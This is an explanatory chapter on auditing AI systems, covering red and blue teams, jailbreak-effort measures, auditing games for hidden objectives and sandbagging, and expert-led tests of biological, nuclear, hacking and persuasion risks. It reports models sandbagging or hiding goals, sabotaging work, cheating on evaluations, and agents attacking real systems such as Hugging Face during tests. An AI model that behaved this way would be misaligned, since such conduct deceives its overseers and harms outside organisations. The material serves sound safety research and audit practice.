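In the meantime, the auditor's conclusions depend on the claim. One well-documented case can disprove a developer's statement that its agent never hides failures. To estimate how often the agent hides them, the auditor needs more than six striking examples and must know how many transcripts someone searched to find those six. If the results still conflict when the report is due, the auditor should publish both, state which one the conclusion relies on, and name the test that would resolve the conflict.

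## Red teams and blue teams in an audit

In an audit, the red team attacks a model or its safeguards, and the blue team works against it. Both terms are older than AI, and in AI they describe two quite different contests.

### From war games to AI

The colours come from war games. In American exercises during the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet side, and officers on the red team had to act as the enemy would. Computer-security specialists borrowed the idea. Their red teams break into a client's network with the client's permission, while the blue team, usually the client's own security staff, tries to detect the intruders and shut them out.

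Tests of AI safeguards also use a red team and a blue team. The red team tries to get a model to give forbidden help, such as instructions for making a weapon. The blue team runs the defences by maintaining the filters, reviewing suspicious conversations and banning accounts.

In an auditing game, the red team trains a hidden flaw into a model and the blue team has to find it. The blue team here acts as the auditor, and the game tests its methods. "The blue team lost" can therefore mean either that a company's defences failed or that auditors missed a flaw, so a report should specify the kind of exercise.

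In purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together. After each attack, the red team explains what it did, the blue team looks for traces of it in the logs, and the two adjust the defences and try again. This repairs weaknesses quickly, but it can't show whether the defenders would have noticed an attack they hadn't been told about. An auditor who wants to know that should run an unannounced test first.

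### What an attack can prove

One successful attack proves that a failure exists if the auditor can repeat it and the answer is actually harmful. A model may comply with a request for weapons instructions but give instructions that don't work. AISI cautions that its measure of compliance does not capture whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. Specialists therefore have to read the answers before anyone concludes how dangerous the failure was.

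When a red team fails to break a safeguard, the exercise shows only that this team, with this much time and access, did not find a way through. Suppose experts attack a safeguard for 40 hours and fail. If their chance of success is the same every hour, a safeguard that takes them 13 hours to break on average would still have about a 5% chance of surviving all 40. The exercise is therefore good evidence that this team would need more than 13 hours on average, but the average could be 20 hours or 2,000. This is only a rough guide, because real teams learn as they go or run out of ideas.

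Developers can easily claim more than this. The Frontier Model Forum's list of common flaws in safety arguments includes treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. It also includes overconfidence about what an adversary can do, when simple techniques might get past the safeguards.

### Measuring a safeguard by the effort needed to break it

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works across many kinds of forbidden requests. With these attacks, the models answered about as accurately as similar models without safeguards. A pass-or-fail test would have given every system the same result, so AISI also recorded how much expert time each attack took.

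One test compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The later system required a new attack and took more than seven hours to break, about 40 times as long.

Each figure comes from one successful search, so luck plays a part. If the chance of success were the same every hour, the search times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the need for a new attack also suggests that the later system was harder to break.

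The effort varies just as much within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, also reports that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In 2026 his team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Comparing this with the seven hours in the earlier test does not show whether safeguards got better or worse in between, because the two tests covered different subjects.

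FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures effort in money, estimating what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions in July 2026. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs across the four models differed by more than a hundredfold. The identical conditions make the comparison fairer than one between separate tests, although an attacker with a method that FAR.AI did not try might pay far less.

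An auditor should record the hours worked, the team's experience, the number of attempts, the computing costs and the version of the model attacked, so that results can be compared. The report should also state whether the team could see why an attempt had failed, since an attacker who knows which filter stopped a request can work around it faster.

Hours and dollars measure how hard an attack is to discover. But once somebody has published it, an attack that took an expert seven hours to invent could take a novice a minute to copy. Automation can also make discovery easier, so any figure for expert hours needs a date. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

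A public competition can involve far more people than an audit team. AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI ran one in which members of the public attacked AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them take actions. AISI reports that participants found 62,000 vulnerabilities across different sectors. This number doesn't measure how weak the agents were, because it depends on how many people took part and how often they tried, and many entries may have exploited the same weakness.

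The competition was more useful for comparing models. AISI selected attacks from it and measured how often they succeeded against models of different ability. Scores on a test of difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into it, and that more capable models are not automatically safer.

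### Evidence from the defenders

Counting a red team's successes misses much of what protects the public. A developer that fails to block a harmful request may still notice it an hour later, ban the account and repair the weakness. An auditor needs evidence about the blue team to assess this later response.

Suppose the red team sends 40 weapons requests from ordinary customer accounts over a week without telling the developer's reviewers about the test. The developer's filter blocks 25. Of the 15 that get answers, the reviewers notice six within a day and three more by the end of the week, and never notice the other six. The filter stopped 63% of the requests, and 15% were neither blocked nor noticed. Noticing a request late can't undo the answer, but it may stop the attacker from asking for more. This helps much more when building the weapon would take dozens of answers, since an attacker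 who needs only one already has it.

To measure how quickly the company responds, the auditor can record when the red team reported each weakness, when someone at the company confirmed it and when the repair reached every product. An average can hide important cases, so the report should also give the longest delay.

The Star quotes Davies as saying that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". The auditor then has to check whether the repair holds, so the red team should attack again. If the original attack now fails 50 times out of 50, but eight of 20 reworded versions still succeed, the company has blocked particular wording without fixing the weakness. The team should also send some legitimate questions, because a filter that blocks all chemistry questions would also stop every repeated attack. The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies that people have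 already downloaded.

Outside teams have also begun to red-team the systems AI companies use to monitor their own agents. METR found new vulnerabilities at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

### Games that test the auditors

When an audit finds nothing wrong, nobody knows whether the model was sound or the auditors missed something. Auditors can find out by playing an auditing game, though only for one model at a time, because the red team knows which flaws it planted in that model.

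In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues described such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue high marks from the automated scoring system used in training, even where that system was mistaken, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the aim was. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams could study the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This suggests that access helped, but only one team had restricted access, so differences in skill or luck could also explain the result.

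People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh every time, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave them the same model in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it became fixed on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, since the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents.

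### The sandbagging game

Three teams out of four is an encouraging result, but the auditors did much worse in AISI's game of December 2025. The game was about sandbagging, in which a model hides its real ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a red team and a blue team of three or four people each, with a referee.

The red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. With the trigger, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher, so that the red team could prove it had the ability. The other three models were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits to mislead the auditors. One overused double negatives and another switched languages in the middle of its reasoning.

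The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also retrain the models. It estimated how likely it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate before retraining | Estimate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
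| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

After the first stage, the blue team had classified only Oak correctly. That was partly luck, because its strongest suspicion concerned a reasoning test on which Oak was not sandbagging. The team also said it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was hiding its ability on most of the tests. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes seemed to come from limited ability.

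Retraining raised the total to two correct out of five, which is no better than guessing. Tossing a coin for each model would give two or fewer correct answers half the time. The blue team caught Cedar because training it on a single correct answer greatly improved its scores. The team missed Oak because it ran out of time to retrain the model on hacking puzzles, and training on other subjects made no difference to Oak's scores on those puzzles.

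Later analysis showed that training on one worked example from the relevant test was enough to restore the full ability of both sandbagging models. But this training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging before they measure a model's ability, even if they can't tell whether there was any. This would help an auditor who needs an accurate score, but not one who needs to know whether the model was deceiving its testers.

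The game had one blue team and very few models, so it doesn't establish a general detection rate. But it shows that a careful team can spend 240 hours and still flag the wrong models.

### Larger and easier games

An easier game in January 2026 produced a much better result. Anthropic's researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one human auditor identified all five correctly within the two hours allowed.

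The human auditor worked from about 2,100 transcripts that Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, had produced. Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had marked the damning transcripts from the other two correctly, but averaging hid their high scores among thousands of conversations with milder oddities. The auditor found both saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Auditors who rely on overall scores could easily miss saboteurs in the same way.

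AuditBench lets researchers compare auditing tools on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, some invent citations, and some quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into the models in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

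An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised the rate to 58% by using a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that examined a model's internals helped in some cases, but one meant to make models more honest cut the rate to 22.3%, because the models reported faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

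How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. A company could report either figure as its auditors' detection rate, depending on which models it used in the trial.

These results seem to conflict on how much access auditors need. The best tools in AuditBench used only prompts and answers, but those methods failed badly in AISI's game. This is probably because the two tests involved different kinds of flaw. A habit such as flattery appears in a model's answers if the auditor finds the right situation, but when a model imitates a weaker one well, its answers contain nothing suspicious.

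All 56 AuditBench models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark rewards suspicion and cannot measure false accusations. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a later experiment with some of these models in which the auditor could conclude that there was no hidden behaviour. The auditor still produced false positives, often by naming a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit most models. Future auditing games should include harmless models, as AISI's did, because a developer that delays a sound model on bad evidence will be less willing to listen to auditors next time.

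### From planted flaws to natural ones

A planted flaw gives researchers a known answer, but it may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. It may be easier because narrow extra training tends to leave readable traces inside a model, while a natural flaw might be spread more widely. It may be harder because the red team has trained the model to escape detection. AISI's sandbagging models never had to work out when to underperform, so their written reasoning contained no plan to do so. Taylor and colleagues think this setup represents a malicious developer better than an accident of training.

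A 58% success rate on planted flaws is therefore not an estimate of how many natural flaws an auditor would find. The games are better for ruling methods out. A method is not good enough for a real audit if it misses a saboteur that makes no attempt to hide, and catching one is only an easy test. Missing a flaw that experts spent weeks disguising is weaker evidence against a method, though it shows what a determined developer could hide.

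### When the test itself does harm

In summer 2026, models under evaluation attacked real systems in tests run by three different organisations.

METR's investigators later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. The agents should have been isolated from one another, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's misconfigured tests went back to April.

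In the third case, AISI, a government evaluator, ran two hacking challenges 122 times from 25 to 28 July, using several models. Cyber Daily reports that in 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the attempts failed and that, to the best of its knowledge, they did no real-world harm.

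AISI had provided internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Out-Law, a legal news service, adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated. But some misconduct was foreseeable, because on 21 July, four days before the runs began, AISI had announced that it found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

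### Rules of engagement

Security testers work under rules of engagement, a written agreement that sets out what they may attack, how they may attack it, and who can stop them. These three cases suggest what the agreement should contain when the attacker is an AI agent that may not follow it.

Testers should check that the test environment is isolated by trying to reach the internet from inside it before the runs begin, and again after every change to the setup. Anthropic's instructions described an isolated environment that did not exist. AISI has used frontier models to search its own research platform for such mistakes. Isolation should also cover contact between agents, as the attack on Hugging Face shows.

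**A model without safeguards should not also have an open network.** Testers who need such a model can let it connect only to named targets or give it a simulated internet. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models, a finding from simulations that put no real organisation at risk. But models may recognise a simulation. In an April 2026 experiment, an agent inside one of AISI's closed environments worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its operators.

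The agent's instructions should name the permitted targets and forbid everything else. Testers who want to learn whether an agent would stay within reasonable limits without being told can leave those instructions out if the network itself blocks any action outside the test.

Somebody should monitor outgoing traffic throughout a test and have the authority to stop it without asking permission. AISI began its investigation within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, but the activity had started three days earlier. OpenAI was slower, establishing only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

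A plan for accidents, agreed in advance, should name who preserves the records, who warns the owners of affected systems and who informs the public. AISI ended its tests and published an account a week after the discovery. An evaluator that causes an incident has the same reason as a developer to play it down, so someone else should review what happened.

The agreement should also cover the auditor's own security, because a red team's notes would help a real attacker. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

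### The charge that red teaming is for show

A company can easily use red teaming as publicity. It can hire an inexperienced team for three days, leave out its weakest product and announce that outside experts attacked its model before launch. Even a serious exercise may change nothing. AISI broke every system it tested, and companies have kept releasing models that experts can break.

The best reply is that attacks have become harder. AISI links this to the extra layers of defence that several companies have added, and to their greater effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. It also argues that imperfect safeguards are worthwhile because they delay the spread of cheap, widely available dangerous abilities, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. On this view, a red team that always gets through eventually is still useful if its work makes the delay longer.

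This reply is convincing for biological misuse but much less so elsewhere. A model that resists for five hours on one subject and 10 minutes on another has safeguards mainly where its developer chose to invest. To check whether an exercise is more than publicity, an auditor can ask before it starts which result would delay the launch and who would decide.

Naming the models in published results would also put pressure on companies. AISI's comparison of two systems does not identify them, and journalists who watched its red team extract a recipe for a lethal mixture agreed to withhold the model's name for safety reasons. FAR.AI names the models it ranks, which helps customers avoid the weak ones but also shows attackers which to target. Giving the company a set period to fix the weakness before publication would reduce that danger, as it does for ordinary software.

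Out-Law reports that some commentators asked whether the summer's incidents were the opposite kind of show, a stunt in which alarming failures advertise how powerful a model is. That is hard to believe in AISI's case, because AISI sells no models and had to admit that it had lost control of its own test.

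## Why auditors need experts in weapons, hacking and social engineering

When a red team gets a forbidden answer out of a model, someone has to decide whether the answer would help a real attacker. An auditor who understands AI and statistics but has never worked in a laboratory or investigated a fraud may not be able to tell.

The argument for bringing in specialists is that serious harm usually depends on a few difficult steps among many easy ones, and people who have worked in the field know which steps are difficult, while outsiders mostly have to guess. A model can also describe a difficult step fluently but get it wrong in a way that neither a layperson nor a judge model would notice. Some of the knowledge needed to notice the mistake is secret or too dangerous to share. If this is all true, a test that no specialist helped design or grade can overestimate or underestimate the danger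 a model poses.

Suppose a quiz on a dangerous process has 20 questions, two of which concern the step where most people fail. Model A answers only the other 18 correctly and scores 90%, while model B answers the two hard questions and five others correctly and scores 35%. If anyone could look up the 18 easier answers, model B would be far more useful to an attacker, but a non-specialist would call model A more dangerous.

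### A test written by virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published in 2025, covers the difficult steps directly. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, most of which include an image. Each question describes a practical laboratory problem and asks what has gone wrong or what to do next. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material but often depend on tacit knowledge, know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. The writers also aimed for questions whose answers nobody could find online.

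SecureBio recommends a question format in which the person or model must select every correct statement in a list and none of the incorrect ones. With four statements, a blind guess would be right about 6% of the time. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%.

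Ho and Berg think this test is a much better indicator of real danger than two others that developers commonly used. One consists largely of textbook-style questions about hazardous subjects. In the other, the model has to find an error deliberately inserted into a published laboratory procedure. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could simply use the correct published version. Someone who knew only that the test involved laboratory procedures might easily have missed this flaw.

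Developers can still misread a good test. Anthropic's model card for Claude 4 described the virology test as saturated, meaning too easy to measure further progress, because the model had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg considered this a mistake, since even the best model was getting more than half the questions wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a newer model, is more careful. It gives results only for the 107 questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%, and warns readers not to treat them as results for the whole test.

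A low score on a test like this is good evidence that a model would add little to the danger. A high score is harder to interpret, because answering a question about a laboratory problem is very different from solving it at the bench. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio's account of its own work, acknowledges that nobody yet knows how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk.

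### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied what beginners could do with a model's help. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff taught them to work safely but did not give them procedures or tell them which materials to use.

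The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. These included o3, which had scored about twice as well as expert virologists on the written test. Yet four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Only nine people finished, too few to show that AI was no help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that a study of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

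The volunteers' progress suggests that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened their original one, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

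### Why high scores did not become finished work

This is partly because experts write the test questions. They describe problems in the right technical terms and include the details that matter. A beginner may not know which details matter, or even that something has gone wrong.

Beginners also have trouble recognising a bad answer. In the DNA assembly task, models frequently gave the volunteers wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the other group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. This supports the claim that laypeople miss fluent mistakes. An auditor without laboratory training, reading the same conversations, might also have scored many of the wrong answers as help.

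Some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups of volunteers rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Volunteers who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and people with more practice at using AI might have benefited more from the same models.

Long procedures also make it hard to see AI's benefit in the final result. If a job has ten steps and a beginner has a 70% chance of completing each one, the chance of completing all ten is about 3%. If AI raises the chance to 80% at every step, the chance of finishing rises to about 11%. That is nearly four times as high, but in two groups of 75, about two people would finish without AI and about eight with it. If AI helped with nine steps and left the hardest one unchanged, the difference could be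 too small to notice.

The volunteers also had advantages that an attacker might lack, including a fully equipped laboratory and a supply of materials. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and much stronger motivation. As Ho and Berg note, a laboratory study can therefore overestimate or underestimate the help a real attacker would get.

By late 2026, the models in the trial were more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. An auditor with a few weeks cannot repeat an eight-week trial for each new model. The trial is most useful for interpreting written tests, because it shows how little a beginner may gain from a model that outscores experts.

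### Reviewing a developer's judgement about biology

A developer has to decide what the results of its tests and trials mean for its thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel weapons. It used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give these people significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

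Checking that conclusion requires knowing what the scarce experts do. Suppose a model can do most of a specialist's reading and planning but regularly chooses experiments that will fail. A team with one good specialist could ignore the bad suggestions and work much faster, while a team without one might waste a year. Such a model helps significantly but does not substitute for the expert. To judge whether a real model fits this description, a reviewer must be able to recognise which experiments will fail.

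SecureBio has the job of reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Its staff can ask whether Anthropic tested the right steps, whether the company's graders would have noticed a subtle mistake, and whether the evidence rules out substitution or only fails to show it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports but has not done so.

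SecureBio also has ties to the industry. Mueller and Donoughe say that it licenses its tests to several leading developers, and some have used its lists of dangerous topics to filter their training data. A SecureBio reviewer may therefore have to judge results from SecureBio's own tests, or safeguards that colleagues helped to design. An auditor could ask a second biologist who had no part in that work to review the most important judgements.

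Auditors may also need specialists to recognise misuse in real conversations. A request from a state weapons programme could look like ordinary medical research to someone who didn't know what such programmes need. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks reviewed Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse before it was published. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him calling the findings "chilling examples" of state weapons developers using leading models. His opinion carries weight, but readers have to rely on it because Anthropic cannot safely publish everything they would need to check the findings themselves.

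Developers sometimes withhold details that would pose little danger if published. Ho and Berg examined an Anthropic trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without Claude Opus 4. People without the model scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. That threshold would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores. Publishing the range would hardly have helped anyone build a weapon. A specialist on the audit team can tell the developer which details are too dangerous to release, which leaves it less excuse to withhold the rest.

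### Nuclear weapons and cleared staff

Even a good physicist from outside government may not know which answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. A model might combine several public facts into something close to a secret, and only a person who knew the secret would recognise it. A private auditor would have no lawful way to get the classified information needed to check the model's answers.

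Anthropic therefore asked for help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, using a top secret environment.

After a year of this work, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish possible weapons work from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign. The company announced the result on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

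The two sides then had to test the classifier without revealing the NNSA's secrets or Anthropic's users' conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples that the NNSA had supplied and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA then checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, with 96.2% of all labels correct.

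These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. In ordinary use, weapons conversations are very rare, so even a low false-alarm rate would matter. If one conversation in 100,000 were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged one benign conversation in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real case. A test with a few hundred artificial prompts could not rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000.

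The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of its real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic found that a second program, which summarised groups of flagged conversations together, could recognise these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Those prompts were deliberately concerning, so catching them is weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch somebody trying to hide.

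Cleared government staff were necessary here, but their involvement makes independent checking harder. An outside auditor without a clearance can confirm that the classifier is running and measure how often it flags ordinary physics homework, but cannot judge whether the list of warning signs is complete. The audit report should say that this part of the conclusion depends on the NNSA's judgement. Ideally, a second cleared team would attack the finished system, since the people who supplied the warning signs also checked the test labels.

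### Realistic targets and important flaws in hacking tests

Hacking specialists are useful before the test begins because they know what a real target looks like. An inexperienced tester might build a practice network in which every machine has one weakness and each weakness leads to the next. Real networks contain many machines of no use to an attacker, weaknesses that give no further access, and staff who investigate strange activity, so a model that completes the exercise might fail against a real company. But real networks also contain mistakes that a tester would not think to include, so a model that fails the exercise might still succeed against a careless organisation. AISI's counts of completed attacks on simulated networks depend on these design choices.

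Specialists also judge whether a model's success matters. Suppose a model examines a widely used program and reports 40 security flaws. A specialist finds that 22 of the reports describe the same few mistakes in different words, and that 12 describe flaws that are harmless in any normal installation. The program's developers fixed another five last year, and the model may have seen the fixes in training. The last flaw is new and would expose every customer's data. Reporting 40 flaws would overstate how much useful work the model did, but dismissing the results as mostly worthless would miss the one flaw that could cause a disaster.

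The specialist would then compare this with what attackers can already do. The model adds little if a free program finds the same flaw in ten minutes, but if professional teams had studied the code for years and missed it, the finding is important evidence of the model's ability.

A fluent but wrong answer is less likely to fool an auditor in hacking than in biology, because a tester can run the attack on an isolated copy of the program and often learn within minutes whether it works. An AI researcher with good tools can therefore measure some hacking abilities without much specialist help. Hacking experience matters more for judging whether the target was realistic and how much damage the attack could do elsewhere.

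### Phishing tests and their human participants

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving away access, money or information. Its success depends on how people react, so auditors need human participants to measure it well. A language model can play the victim in an early test, but someone still has to check whether real people would respond the same way.

Phishing messages are designed to get recipients to click a link or reveal something private. In an early study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 112 people received emails. Between 30% and 44% clicked on messages written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for messages that followed a set of human-designed rules. Heiding and colleagues then tested spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors each message to the recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*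 (2024) reports a click rate of 54% for both fully automated AI messages and messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails used as a control.

That trial had 101 participants. If they were split evenly among its four types of message, each group had about 25 people, and the 95% confidence interval for a 54% click rate would run from roughly 35% to 73%. The AI may have matched the experts, or been noticeably better or worse. The two studies also used different messages and participants, so the rise in the AI's click rate does not measure how much the models improved.

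A fraud investigator would ask what happens after the victim clicks. The victim may notice a strange web address, telephone the bank or refuse to type a password. Some frauds depend on weeks of conversation, which an email test does not measure. A model with a mediocre click rate might still be dangerous if it could keep up hundreds of those conversations at once. A fraud specialist can tell the auditor which of these stages usually stops criminals, so that the test measures how much the model helps with that stage.

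Ethics review shapes these tests because they involve deceiving people. Participants who are told that a fake message is coming will be on their guard, but if they are told nothing, they haven't agreed to take part. Researchers commonly ask for consent to a loosely described study and explain the deception afterwards. An ethics board can also insist that nobody loses money or gives away a real password. These protections are necessary, but they usually require a test to stop before the step that would cause harm.

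### A large test of persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much careful design can add. The researchers, several of whom work at AISI, compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a political statement, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift in ratings, in percentage points, relative to people who had a neutral chat about something else.

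| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

An auditor who recruited only members of the public would have found the AI's lead to be twice as large as it was over coached debaters. The researchers tried to give the debaters a fair chance by letting them choose the subjects, paying them for about eight hours of preparation and offering them up to £1,000 in winnings.

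The AI's lead depended heavily on speed and length. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Someone testing whether a model could help with scams would therefore need to know what kind of messages real scammers send. Testing only short texts could miss an ability that appears in long emails, while a test with unlimited text could exaggerate the danger of short messages.

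In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate. They worked with a British fundraising firm whose canvassers had raised money for Save the Children for years. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The result is evidence of an ability that a fraudster might use, but giving part of a small bonus to a well-known charity is very different from sending savings to a stranger, so the result doesn't show how many people would fall for a fraud.

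When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters to an auditor worried about elections, because most of the effect might be gone by polling day, but it matters much less to one worried about a scam that takes ten minutes.

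### When the experts are wrong

Experts often disagree about the hardest questions, which are the ones an auditor most needs them to answer. Ho and Berg note that some of the virology test's problems are so specialised that they are near the limits of what experts agree on. The experts' average score of 22.1% may therefore partly reflect disputes about the right answers. An auditor can ask several specialists to answer independently before they see the official key, and report separately on any question where the specialists disagree.

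Specialists can also misjudge their own field. Before the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. In a separate survey, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. The actual results were much lower, at 6.6% and 5.2%. Hong and colleagues also expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the volunteers without AI managed it.

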